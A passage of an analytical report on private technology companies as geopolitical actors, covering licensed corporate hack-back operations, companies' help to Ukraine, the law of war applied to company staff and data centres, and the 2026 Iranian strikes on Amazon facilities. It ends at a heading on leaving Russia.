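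The state concerned will judge a company's hack by its own standard. If an American company destroys a server that Russian intelligence shares with a gang, Moscow may see an American attack on its intelligence service. *Private Sector Hackers*, by the law firm Steptoe, warns that a state could respond by hacking the company, and that escalation could hurt companies that never joined the programme. Steptoe also names scam centres in Southeast Asia as an obvious target, though politicians and senior officials there may protect the criminals.

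The best reason for a hacking-back programme is that some governments shelter criminal hackers. Russia does not extradite its hackers, and a hosting company protected by a sympathetic government can ignore an American court. Damaging a gang's computers may then be the only way to interrupt its work. Hacking back is therefore most useful against gangs that a government protects, but attacking them is also most likely to provoke a government.

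### Should governments license companies to hack?

Supporters argue that too few people are available to do the work. Hardy cites Tom Uren, a security analyst, who argues that the FBI can pursue only the most important groups, while the National Security Agency and Cyber Command have other priorities. Companies could pursue some of the other groups. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) reports that American consumers lost more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025. The figure does not show how much of this loss hacking could prevent, since many frauds require only a phone call.

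Jason Healey, who studies cyber conflict at Columbia University, told Cybersecurity Dive that he would have hated the idea ten or fifteen years ago. He now accepts it, provided the government sets specific criteria for judging whether it is working or making things worse. That condition would be hard to meet, because Microsoft still cannot show how much its takedowns reduce hacking overall, and secret operations would be harder to assess.

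The security expert Bruce Schneier opposes licensing. In *Is “Hackback” Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?*, Schneier (2026) objects that a counterattack punishes people whom no court has found guilty, and warns that the computer an attack seems to come from may belong to another victim. He wrote this in April, before the memorandum. Federal approval answers part of his complaint about vigilantes but does little for due process. In a court-ordered takedown, a judge at least examines the company's evidence. Under the memorandum, officials approve the operation themselves and need a judge only when another law requires one, as it might if the target were American.

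Paul Rosenzweig, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, considers hacking into criminals' computers an essentially governmental function. More practically, he objects that reaching a Russian gang usually means going through computers in other countries, whose governments will object. He also told Cybersecurity Dive that companies would quite likely violate the ban on piracy. That seems doubtful, because the law of the sea defines piracy as violence for private ends, and these companies would be following government instructions.

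Corn raises a problem that vetting cannot solve. An intelligence agency may be secretly reading messages on a gang's server when a company asks permission to wipe the server. The agency can protect its access only by objecting, and the company learns something even from an unexplained refusal. Government agencies already struggle to avoid disrupting one another's operations, and Corn expects that involving companies will make this much harder.

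Licensing is easier to justify for surveillance than for destruction. Google's look inside the computer in Taiwan helped other victims, and a mistaken search usually does less harm than a mistaken deletion. But surveillance still breaks foreign law, and the memorandum expressly allows companies to use it to prepare for an effects operation.

### A hospital on the same server

An invented case shows how these rules might work. A ransomware gang in Russia rents space on a server in Portugal. The server belongs to a Portuguese hosting company and also holds the medication records of a hospital in Porto. An American security company correctly identifies the gang, breaks in and wipes the whole server. The hospital has to cancel operations while it restores its records.

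If the company acted alone, it broke American and Portuguese law. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty bill would not have protected it, because the company destroyed other people's data and endangered patients. Schneier's fear of misidentification does not apply here, since the company had correctly identified its attacker and the gang was using the server. But the company did not know who else was using it.

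Under the August memorandum, the two directors would have had to review the plan first. If they had known that the hospital used the server, they could not have approved the wipe, because it was likely to cause serious injury. But the planners of an operation may not know who else uses a shared server, and it is not obvious that an operation is "likely" to injure patients if nobody knows they are at risk. A surveillance operation or a call to the hosting company might have revealed that the hospital was there. The company could also have closed the gang's account without affecting the hospital's.

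The memorandum also requires a company to stop and report when it exceeds its approved limits. Its examples are all American people and computers, but affecting a hospital abroad would presumably also count as exceeding the limits if the approval covered only the gang's files. Stopping would help if the company noticed the medical records before it began deleting files, but after that the hospital would depend on its backups.

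The hospital might not be compensated. It could sue the company in the United States, but the company would claim the law enforcement exemption. The $1 million bond would not help, because the company forfeits it only for breaking its contract, and wiping the server as instructed would not break it. The Portuguese government would probably complain to Washington, which had approved the operation, while Portuguese prosecutors could still charge the employees who carried it out.

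## Company support for a country at war

Technology companies began helping Ukraine when Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. They had no arrangement like the one in the August 2026 memorandum, which lets companies hack for the US government under contract, on targets officials have approved. Much of the early help came without a request from an allied state or payment from Ukraine, according to Schroeder's *Building the digital front line* (2025), which draws on interviews with executives.

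Wartime support means defence, infrastructure or information that a company gives to a state at war. A company provides defence when it blocks malicious software on a ministry's computers, infrastructure when it stores the ministry's records abroad, and information when it warns about the enemy's hackers.

A company's control over its support also depends on who pays. A company that donates its services decides what to give and when to stop, while a belligerent that buys them can hold the company to a contract. Sometimes an allied government pays contractors to do work that the belligerent assigns. *Evaluating the International Support to Ukrainian Cyber Defense* (Beecroft, 2022) describes one such programme, in which Britain's foreign ministry funds commercial security companies and Ukrainian agencies assign their tasks.

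### The night before the invasion

On 23 February, about ten hours before the first missiles, Microsoft detected a wiper, a program that erases the data on computers it infects. It hit about 300 systems in Ukrainian government agencies and companies, Microsoft executive Tom Burt said in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2022). Microsoft named it FoxBlade and warned the Ukrainian government. Within three hours, the company had also updated its antivirus software, Defender, to recognise FoxBlade. Because Defender updates over the internet, Microsoft could protect computers in Kyiv from its offices near Seattle.

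Burt then contacted Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser at the White House. She asked whether Microsoft would consider sharing details of the code with the Baltic states, Poland and other European countries, according to a *New York Times* account quoted in NextDraft's *Shall We Play a Game?*. By that account, Microsoft had alerted Kyiv and blocked the program before it spoke to the White House, and it could have declined Neuberger's request.

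Microsoft was more deferential about publicly accusing Russia. Burt first consulted the American and Ukrainian governments because he did not want to disrupt delicate talks, and both told him to go ahead (WYSU, 2022).

A few days into the war, Microsoft's *Digital technology and the war in Ukraine* stressed that it was "a company and not a government or a country". It also disclosed that Microsoft was advising Ukraine on defending its military institutions against cyberattacks and sharing information with NATO and American officials. Defending an army's computers is compatible with the "Digital Switzerland" that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed in 2017, because it helps nobody attack. Sharing information with NATO, whose members were arming Ukraine, is harder to call neutral, and helping an army may also make the company a target.

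### Moving a state's records abroad

A week before the invasion, the Ukrainian government still ran entirely on servers in its own buildings because a data protection law barred public bodies from using the public cloud. On 17 February parliament amended the law to allow ministries to move their data to other countries. Soon afterwards, one of Russia's early missile strikes hit a government data centre, according to Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022).

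On the day of the invasion, Amazon staff met Ukrainian officials over lunch at the embassy in London. The Stack reports that the Amazon staff left with a paper list of the applications to save. Amazon sent three Snowballs, rugged storage units about the size of a suitcase, from Dublin to Poland. They reached Kraków on Saturday morning and Ukraine that night, and Ukrainian officials helped take them overland to Kyiv.

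Officials copied data from government servers onto the units, which then left the country by road so that Amazon could load the contents into its cloud. Road transport can be faster for large amounts of data, because sending a petabyte (a million gigabytes) over a one-gigabit-per-second line takes about three months.

By the fourth month of the war, Amazon had received more than 10 petabytes of data from 42 government authorities, 24 universities and dozens of companies. The data included the land registry, which records who owns each property and will matter when people rebuild. PrivatBank, which serves 40 percent of the population, moved 270 applications and 4 petabytes of client data in less than 45 days.

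Microsoft did similar work on a similar scale. Within ten weeks, the company and more than 90 Ukrainian digital officers had moved many of the central government's most important systems and data to the cloud. It provided free services to 20 ministries and more than 100 state agencies and state-owned companies, with the data stored in data centres across Europe.

Ukraine had become less vulnerable to Russian missiles but more dependent on American companies. With Russian troops advancing on Kyiv, this was an easy choice. Citing Ukraine's experience, Microsoft warned other governments that "sovereign" data centres inside their own borders may suit peacetime but not war. The military reasoning is sound, but Microsoft sells the alternative, which is storage abroad. A government that wants a copy of its records abroad could also keep it with a European company or in an ally's own data centre.

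### Google's maps and alerts

Google extended Project Shield, its free service that protects websites from floods of traffic meant to knock them offline. It covered more than 150 sites belonging to news outlets, human rights groups and political organisations, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Disrupters and Defenders* (2022).

Google's changes to Google Maps affected the fighting more directly. The app, designed for commuters, estimates traffic and crowds from the movements of people's phones. At the start of the war, observers used it to spot Russian troops near the border. But the same features could also reveal Ukrainian troops or a crowd of civilians to Russian gunners. Google had to decide who could see this information, and it turned the features off for Ukraine.

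In March 2022 Google also began sending air-raid alerts to Android phones in Ukraine, based on the government's warnings. Ajax Systems, a Ukrainian maker of security equipment, helped too. Its informal conversation with officials led to an improved national alert system in less than a month.

### What the help was worth and how long it lasted

Most published figures for the aid come from the donors. Smith's total for Microsoft appears in GZERO Media's *Russia freezing out Ukrainian civilians because it can't beat military*, and Amazon published its own. The other figures below come from *Cyber Defense Assistance and Ukraine* (Rattray and Lee, 2025). Rattray runs the Cyber Defense Assistance Collaborative (CDAC), which coordinates companies' help for Ukraine.

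| Provider | Amount | What it covers | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $423 million | Aid of all kinds, by late 2022 | Microsoft |
| Amazon | More than $75 million | Cloud services and relief goods, such as blankets and medical supplies | Amazon |
| 32 companies working through CDAC | More than $40 million | Security tools, intelligence and training, by October 2024 | CDAC |
| US government | More than $82 million | Cyber aid, February 2022 to August 2024 | US government |
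| Ten governments in the Tallinn Mechanism | More than €200 million | Civilian cyber aid, by December 2024 | The governments |

These figures are not directly comparable. Microsoft had counted $239 million in support by June 2022, but only $107 million of that was for moving the government to the cloud. The rest included help for businesses, charities and refugees. A company can also value software it gives away at the usual price, even though an extra copy costs little to supply. The two government figures may overlap, because the United States belongs to the Tallinn Mechanism, which coordinates donors' aid.

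Independent researchers have counted the companies more successfully than the money. *Big Tech in Taiwan* (Bresnick, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identifies at least 18 American technology companies that helped Ukraine, mostly free of charge.

By early 2025 companies were mostly maintaining their existing services, but new requests and projects had fallen sharply. Rattray and Lee attribute the decline partly to success, since Ukraine's systems had held up and Russian hackers seemed less frightening. They also found that some donors were tired, that nobody had set aside money for large projects, and that companies were unsure whether their help was working. Licences intended as one-off gifts kept coming up for renewal. In August 2025 Bresnick told Lawfare that several companies were still helping, though the public was hearing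 less about their work.

### How much difference did it make?

Microsoft made the strongest claims about how much the companies helped. In June 2022 it reported that Russia had launched waves of destructive attacks on 48 Ukrainian agencies and businesses, and concluded that cyber defences had "proven stronger" than the attacks. It credited better threat intelligence, antivirus software that it could update remotely, and the move to the cloud.

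A dozen specialists criticised this report in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts question Microsoft’s Ukraine report*. Their main example was its claim that Russia had combined cyber and conventional weapons in an assault on a nuclear power plant. Microsoft's evidence was that a Russian group had been moving through the power company's network the day before the assault. Thomas Rid, the historian of attribution, objected that this intrusion was not a weapon and did not show that the hackers had reached the plant. Some critics suspected Microsoft of using the report to market its products, though one of them worked for its competitor SentinelOne. Microsoft stood by its findings and replied that it had written the report for policymakers as well as technical readers.

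The report also put the success rate of Russian intrusions against targets outside Ukraine at 29 percent, but this figure is of little use for judging how well Ukraine's own defences worked.

Ukrainian officials agreed with Microsoft about the value of foreign help. They told Beecroft that it had let them respond to far more incidents than they could have handled alone, and had helped to stop an attack on the electricity grid. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister for digital transformation, credited Amazon's leaders with a decision that "saved the Ukrainian government and economy" (Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022)). The officials knew their own networks better than any outsider, but they also needed the donors to keep giving, so they were unlikely to play down the help.

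Bateman (2022), in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, tries to allow for these interests by looking for independent corroboration and giving factual reports of break-ins more weight than interpretations of them. He finds that Russian cyberattacks may have helped the invasion modestly at first, but did negligible damage after the opening weeks. Missiles and shells did far more harm to the same kinds of target.

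Bateman gives three main reasons for the poor results of Russia's cyber operations. Russia's hackers could keep up the necessary pace for only a few weeks. Its armed forces did not plan precisely enough to make good use of hacking. Ukraine and its partners also mounted an exceptional defence, which included years of Ukrainian preparation and the companies' help. He adds that Russia's cyber operations might not have been much more useful even if several of these factors had been reversed. If so, the companies' help could have had little effect on the course of the war even if it was excellent.

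Allied governments deserve some of the credit too. Before the invasion, US Cyber Command sent teams to search for intruders on Ukrainian networks alongside local staff. The US Agency for International Development had spent more than $40 million since 2017 on Ukraine's cyber laws, workforce and protection of critical infrastructure, according to The Cipher Brief's *Equipping U.S. Partners in Cyberspace is a Must*. Even Lee, Amrani and Aungsusuknarumol (2024), one of whom worked for CDAC, attribute Russia's limited success only "in part" to assistance led by companies.

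Foreign help did not stop every serious attack. In December 2023 hackers disrupted Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest telecoms operator, and a year later Russia took the country's state registries offline.

The case that evacuating data helped Ukraine is stronger than the case that the companies' cyber defence did, because it does not depend on how good Russia's hackers were. A copy in Frankfurt would survive a missile strike on a server in Kyiv. Nobody knows which records Ukraine would have lost without the evacuation, and it may be too strong to say that the evacuation saved the government. But a government that could not look up its citizens' taxes, property or qualifications would have struggled to function, even if its army was winning.

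### What the companies gained and could have refused

Nearly every executive Schroeder interviewed gave moral clarity as a reason for helping. One called Ukraine "the easiest of all scenarios" for a company that wanted to help. Executives have an obvious reason to say this, but the explanation is plausible. Few people had the skills Ukraine needed, and many of them disliked working for governments, especially armies. In a March 2022 survey, 89 percent of Americans thought Russia's actions were unjustified, so managers had little reason to fear a backlash from staff or customers.

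Companies also had business reasons to help Ukraine. Many had employees and customers there, and Microsoft had agreed in 2020 to invest $500 million in two data centres in the country. Companies could test their products against one of the world's most capable groups of hackers and use what they learned to protect other customers. Amazon may have gained long-term business, since PrivatBank's head of IT said the bank intended to stay in the cloud after the war.

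Fedorov gave companies more reason to help Ukraine and made it more embarrassing to refuse. He had toured Silicon Valley six months before the invasion, so he already knew many of the people he needed. Between March 2022 and July 2024, he posted 52 requests on social media for help from particular companies. He also publicly thanked companies that helped and criticised those whose business he thought harmed Ukraine's defence. One executive told Schroeder that the posts exploited the companies' desire to outdo one another.

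No law required the companies to give anything away. Amazon could have told the officials in London that its ordinary terms applied, and Microsoft could have protected its existing customers without moving whole ministries at its own expense. Many companies refused Ukrainian requests to help cut ordinary Russians off from the internet. According to the Tony Blair Institute, companies made such decisions case by case, and sometimes one person made them alone.

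Companies found it harder to refuse support once government data had moved to their servers, because closing a ministry's account could shut down part of the state. Beecroft warns that even European governments might be uncomfortable relying on decisions made in "a handful of boardrooms in America".

In *Silicon Valley and War*, an article in the French journal *Politique étrangère*, Nocetti (2026) argues that technology companies were at first caught up in the manoeuvring of states at war but became "decisive actors in their own right". He writes that they shape what societies learn about a war and present themselves as providers of security, and he worries about how this affects states' freedom to decide and act. Social Europe's *War in the time of digital platforms* takes almost the opposite view, that states and platforms increasingly act in close military coordination.

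Bateman's findings suggest that the companies did not determine how the war went, so "decisive" is too strong if it means that they did. "In their own right" is easier to defend. Washington also wanted Ukraine to survive, but many companies acted before any allied government asked them to. When President Trump froze foreign aid for 90 days in January 2025, companies continued their help through CDAC. They were not defying an order, because the freeze did not apply to private gifts, but they were not simply following their government's policy either.

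### Would Taiwan get the same help?

Most of the people Beecroft interviewed regarded Ukraine as an exceptional case. Bresnick found that none of the companies that helped it depended on Russia for revenue, supplies or research. China is much more important to them, and eight of the 18 American companies that helped Ukraine, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, have extensive economic links there (CSET's *Key Takeaways for "Which Ties Will Bind?"*). Palo Alto Networks reportedly decided not to name China in a hacking report, which suggests that such links can influence a company even in peacetime.

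Some companies also have a lot at stake in Taiwan. Google has invested an estimated $1.39 billion there since 2003 and is the only company in Bresnick's study that seems to have a larger presence in Taiwan than in China. About a quarter of Apple's suppliers make components on the island, though Apple also makes many of its products in China. Bresnick does not predict what any company would do, and notes that public opinion and a company's values would matter as well as its assets.

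Rattray and Lee are more optimistic. They write that many Western technology and security companies, including those in CDAC, have already cut most of their ties with China, and many are helping Taiwan. This may be true of specialised security companies, but Ukraine relied on Amazon and Microsoft to evacuate its data, and both still have business and staff in China. Taiwan's government seems to have considered the risk, since it has reportedly avoided the Starlink satellite service because of Elon Musk's extensive links to China.

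Geography could prevent even a willing company from helping a country at war. Bateman asks whether companies could physically help Taiwan, which they could not reach by land. The Snowballs reached Kyiv by road from Poland, and a Chinese blockade would leave Taiwan no such route. If China also cut the undersea cables, Taiwan could not send large amounts of data abroad, and companies would find it harder to update its defences remotely.

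Taiwan would therefore have to do much of what Ukraine did in the first weeks of its war, such as copying essential records abroad, before a war started. Rattray and Lee recommend that countries at risk work out what they would need most and hold exercises with companies. Even with this preparation, a company with large sales in China might stop serving Taiwan once Beijing told it to.

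## Companies under the law of war

When a company defends an army's computers, the other side has a reason to attack the company. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. Lawyers then had to apply the law of war, which states had written with soldiers, bridges and arms factories in mind, to a cloud provider.

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, has no category for companies, so it covers a company's employees as people and its buildings and machines as objects. Either can lose protection without the other losing it. The rules bind every side equally, whoever started the war.

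### Who and what an army may attack

A civilian is, roughly, anyone who does not belong to the armed forces. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The treaty does not define direct participation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets these treaties, proposed three tests in 2009, and an act must meet all of them. Hickey, Glick and colleagues (2026), in *In the Line of Fire*, summarise them for technology companies:

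1. The act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or damage people or objects that the law protects.
2. The act causes that harm directly, or is part of a coordinated operation that does.
3. The purpose of the act, judged objectively, is to support one party by harming another. The person's private motives do not matter.

The ICRC's guidance on direct participation in hostilities does not bind states, and the US Defense Department uses a broader test that also covers acts that substantially help an enemy to keep fighting. Civilians who participate lack a soldier's immunity, so the enemy can prosecute a captured engineer for acts that would be lawful for a soldier.

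Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an army may attack an object only if it is a military objective. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose (meaning intended future use) or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Every other object is civilian. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that customary law binds them to the same basic rules.

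An attack on a military objective must still be proportionate. The expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. There is no formula for comparing the two. The attacker must also take feasible precautions, such as choosing a different weapon or striking when fewer people are in the building.

### Three employees

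Suppose an engineer at an American security company patches the network of a ministry in a country at war. If it is the education ministry, her work keeps intruders out without harming anyone's armed forces, so it fails the ICRC's first test. Routine patching at the defence ministry is probably too remote from the fighting to count as direct participation. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, does not count general maintenance of computer equipment as direct participation. Her claim to civilian protection would be weaker if she repaired the system that relays firing orders during a battle, and weaker still if she disabled the enemy's servers.

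A second employee studies satellite images and sends an army the position of an enemy artillery battery, which the army then shells. His act meets all three tests because the strike harms the enemy's forces, the strike depends on his coordinates, and the purpose of sending them is to help one side against the other. The ICRC's guidance lists transmitting tactical intelligence to attacking forces as an example of direct participation. The enemy may lawfully attack him while he is doing this work. If he had only written the imaging software a year earlier, the ICRC would normally treat him like a worker in an arms factory, who remains a civilian. An engineer who keeps adjusting an AI model that picks out targets falls between these two cases. Hickey and colleagues warn that an aggressive adversary could argue that such work is direct participation.

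The third employee replaces failed drives in a data centre that serves both hospitals and military commanders. His work supports every customer, and any harm to the enemy depends on later decisions by other people. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), raises the possibility that data-centre staff could lose their protection from attack by participating directly in hostilities, but ordinary maintenance should not be enough under the ICRC's tests.

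If commanders rely on a data center, it may be a military objective. The enemy may then attack it while civilian employees are inside, provided that the expected harm to them and other civilians is not excessive. The employees' safety may therefore depend more on who else rents the servers than on the jobs they do.

### When the home state is responsible

A state is not normally responsible for what its companies do abroad. The UN's International Law Commission set out the exceptions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A company's act counts as the state's if the company is in effect a state organ, or if the law gives it governmental powers and it is using them. The act also counts if the company was following the state's instructions or was under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the act as its own.

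The International Court of Justice has set a high standard for finding that a state controlled a private group's conduct. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but was not responsible for their abuses because it did not have effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. A state must also do more than praise private conduct to adopt it as its own. In 1980 the court held Iran responsible for the continued occupation of the American embassy in Tehran because its leaders had endorsed the occupation and decided to maintain it.

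By these standards, most of the help that companies gave Ukraine was their own act, even though Washington welcomed it. Under the American programme of August 2026, by contrast, officials approve each private hacking operation in writing, so the United States would almost certainly be responsible for an operation that followed their instructions. Its responsibility is less clear if a company went beyond them. A state is responsible even for unauthorised acts by a body using governmental powers, but the rule is less strict for a private group that only had instructions.

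Under both the law of state responsibility and the test of discretion, a company carrying out a government's order is an instrument of that government. But the law does not cover a company that guesses what its government wants and does it without being asked.

State responsibility also has no bearing on whether a data centre is a military objective. An army can turn a privately owned building into a target by using it, even if none of the owner's acts are attributable to the state.

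### Neutrality and private aid

Neutrality is the legal position of a state that stays out of a war between other states. A neutral state may not supply arms to either side or let either side use its territory for military operations, and both sides must respect that territory in return. The main treaty on neutrality in land war, the Hague Convention V of 1907, leaves private business largely free. A neutral state does not have to stop companies from exporting arms to a belligerent, or stop a belligerent from using privately owned telegraph or telephone cables. Any restrictions it does impose must apply to both sides.

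Private aid does not usually compromise the home state's neutrality. Microsoft could protect Ukrainian ministries without changing the legal position of the United States. The US government's arms shipments were much harder to reconcile with the traditional rules of neutrality, although many lawyers argue that a state may help a victim of aggression without joining the war.

The distinction between private and public aid has become less clear. Governments now license exports of arms and some software, so a private sale may need their approval. It is also unclear how far the 1907 rule on cables applies to cloud computing, because a data centre that runs targeting software does more than carry messages.

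A company cannot be neutral in this legal sense. Microsoft's proposed "Digital Switzerland" would have given companies' buildings no legal protection.

The UAE and Bahrain hosted American bases. If Iran had attacked only those bases, the strikes might have raised the question of when a belligerent may strike its enemy on neutral soil. But Iran also hit sites with no apparent connection to the bases. According to Just Security, this began an armed conflict between Iran and each country, so humanitarian law, and not just the law of neutrality, governed the attacks on the data centres.

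### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day, 404 Media quoted an Amazon notice that "objects" had struck one of its data centres in the UAE, "creating sparks and fire". Late on 2 March, American time, Amazon acknowledged that drones were the cause. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of the company's status posts, records that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the UAE and that another had landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged buildings and cut the power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage.

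Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, groups of data centres meant to fail independently. Many customers keep a second copy of their data in another zone of the same region. The strikes disabled much of the capacity in two of the UAE's three zones at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that recovery plans designed for a fire or power cut in a single zone therefore failed. Tech Policy Press lists three large Emirati banks, two payment platforms and the ride-hailing company Careem among those that reported outages. Amazon urged customers to move their work out of the Middle East.

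The second attack is less well documented. *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* source who said an Iranian strike had damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed only that an Iranian attack had started a fire at a company it did not name. On 2 April Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed to have hit Amazon in Bahrain and Oracle in Dubai, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). Dubai denied the strike on Oracle, according to the news aggregator *Global News Digest*. Amazon did lose a second zone in Bahrain that month, which took the whole region offline.

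On 21 July the Guard claimed to have "attacked and destroyed" the central infrastructure of Amazon's data centre in Bahrain (w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026)). Bahraini officials said they had intercepted the attack, and Amazon did not confirm any damage (International Business Times' *Iran Claims Cruise Missile Strike Amazon Data Infrastructure In Bahrain* (2026)). *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, treated the attack as real and mentioned satellite images of extensive damage, though the images may show damage from the spring. Amazon's status page reported no change, which is also weak evidence because the region was already offline.

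In September Amazon gave up trying to restore data stored only in its Bahrain region or only in one of the UAE zones, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). Amazon said it had "exhausted every option" for the Bahrain data, according to an AFP report, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (Geo News, 2026). Most customers had already moved or had backups elsewhere. Ukraine had used Amazon's cloud to protect its records from Russian missiles, which worked because the copies were in other countries.

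Iran's data centres also came under attack. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) says that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two in Tehran on 5 March. SMEX attributes this claim to civil society reports and adds that one of the two reportedly had links to the Guard. CNN counted only one American attack on an Iranian data centre.

### What Iran said about the companies

Iran's justifications for the attacks do not fit together well. State television first said that the Guard had struck the sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. State media also claimed that the US military was using AI hosted by Amazon, including Anthropic's Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations.

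Later in March, Tasnim, a news agency with ties to the Guard, published a list of about 30 locations that it called "enemy technology infrastructure". The locations belonged to companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir, as Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews.

On 31 March the Guard threatened 18 companies by name. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* quotes its claim that American technology companies were "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets". The Guard told the companies' employees to leave their workplaces and people living within a kilometre to evacuate. It said that from the following evening it would attack one company's facility for every assassination in Iran. The list included Apple, Microsoft and Palantir, but also JP Morgan, Tesla and the Emirati AI company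 G42. Amazon was not on it, although the Guard said its strike on Amazon two days later fulfilled its warnings.

In July the Guard said that the attack in Bahrain was retaliation for American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin, and that Amazon provided cloud services for US military intelligence. By autumn Iran was openly threatening economic damage. Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026) reported a threat to attack such sites across the region if the war escalated sharply. In November Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that attacks on data centres could set off the "greatest economic crisis of the century" (Cook, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, 2026).

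### Were the data centres lawful targets?

Lawyers broadly agree that a data centre can be a military objective. Scholars told The Intercept (2026) that a cloud that a military runs on can become a target. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) accepts that there is a serious case for treating a data centre as a military objective if it supports intelligence processing, operational planning or AI targeting, but finds no public proof that the sites Iran struck did so.

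The Pentagon uses Amazon's cloud under the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a contract worth up to $9 billion that Amazon shares with three other companies. But Just Security argues that a contract with the company is not enough to make a building a lawful target, because the building itself must contribute to military action. These buildings may not have done so, since Pentagon rules require contractors to keep the Pentagon's data in the United States or on its own premises unless an official authorises an exception. However, armies want AI computing close to the fighting to reduce delays, and other armed forces in the region could have been customers.

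An attacker must determine whether an object is a military objective before striking it. If Iran really attacked the centres to find out what they did, it struck before making that determination. Under the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt must presume that an object is civilian.

Moffet and Travers go further and call the Iranian attacks likely war crimes. They add that the strikes might have been unlawful even if the sites' military use had been proven. A drone cannot pick out the military servers in a shared building, and cloud software may spread military and civilian data across the same machines, so they think a physical attack on such a site is likely to be indiscriminate.

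Just Security is more cautious, because states disagree about buildings with both military and civilian uses. The United States and Israel regard an indivisible building of this kind as a single military objective, so the attacker need not count damage to the civilian servers inside, whereas the ICRC would count it. The American view would therefore help Iran more than the ICRC's if Iran could prove that American forces used the centres.

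The two approaches differ less over effects outside the building. Under both, foreseeable deaths would count if an outage deprived hospital patients of critical care, but the inconvenience of being unable to open a banking app would not. A strike brings less military advantage if the army has copies of its data elsewhere, which makes serious civilian harm harder to justify.

On the public evidence, Moffet and Travers have the stronger case about the March strikes, although Iran may have had intelligence that it did not publish. The later justifications are weaker. A data centre does not become a military objective because the other side struck a power plant or, under the usual interpretation, because attacking it could cause an economic crisis. The United States accepts attacks on some economic targets that sustain an enemy's war effort, but attacks on American families' investments, which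 Rezaei also threatened, would be hard to justify even on that view.

Defending states must also take feasible steps to protect civilians under their control from attack, and Moffet and Travers argue that they should keep military and civilian data centres physically separate. South Korea has a dedicated military data centre, but Israel argues that commercial clouds give it computing power that state-owned centres alone could not. Hickey and colleagues, who advise companies at the law firm Mayer Brown, recommend separation where feasible but warn that many providers cannot achieve it, because a government may buy the same product as other customers.

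### Target or geopolitical actor?

Armies attack bridges and power stations because they are useful, and an attack on a data centre likewise proves only that its owner has something useful. The strikes show most clearly that Amazon met one of the four conditions for a geopolitical actor, having means that matter to states. They show little about its aims or its discretion.

Iran had reasons to attack that did not depend on Amazon's decisions. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that such strikes hurt America's Gulf allies, used up scarce air defences and raised the economic cost of the war. Amazon was also a convenient symbol because it is American. Andrew Reddie, a professor of public policy at Berkeley, told CNN that for Iran the company "might as well have an American flag painted all over it".

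Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) comes close to calling the companies instruments. It argues that Washington made investment in the data centres a "loyalty test" for Gulf states and then put the centres to military use. The first claim has some support in CNN's report that Gulf states promised the United States AI deals worth over $2 trillion, on terms that required them to give up comparable Chinese technology. Supporting the second claim would require evidence about particular buildings, which the lawyers could not find.

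The Guard gave the companies a kind of recognition by naming them separately from the US government and accusing them of helping to choose targets. But it tied its attacks to assassinations, which Apple or Tesla could not have stopped. A state that regarded a company as a counterpart would more likely have demanded something the company could do, such as close an army's account.

A cloud provider can refuse military work in a region, or tell potential attackers which of its sites are purely civilian, as Hickey and colleagues suggest. Either would weaken the legal case for an attack, but might not have saved Amazon's data centres, since Iran also had economic and symbolic reasons to strike them.

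## Cutting off customers

A cut-off is a company's withdrawal of service from a state, an institution or a class of foreign users. For example, a cloud provider that does not want to be involved in a war can stop serving one of the armies.

Most cut-offs have one or more of these causes:

- Orders: the company's home state tells it to stop.
- Sanctions law: a government forbids dealings with a person or organisation, and the company's lawyers decide which services this covers. Overcompliance means going further than the law requires.
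- Terms of use: the customer breaks the company's rules or belongs to a group that the company won't serve, as when an AI company refuses customers with Chinese owners.
- Pressure: employees or investors want the company to drop a customer.

A company has almost no discretion when it is ordered to cut off a customer, but it writes its own terms of use and decides when to enforce them. Cutoffs attributed to sanctions are the hardest to judge, because a company can present its own choice as a legal duty.

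### Leaving Russia

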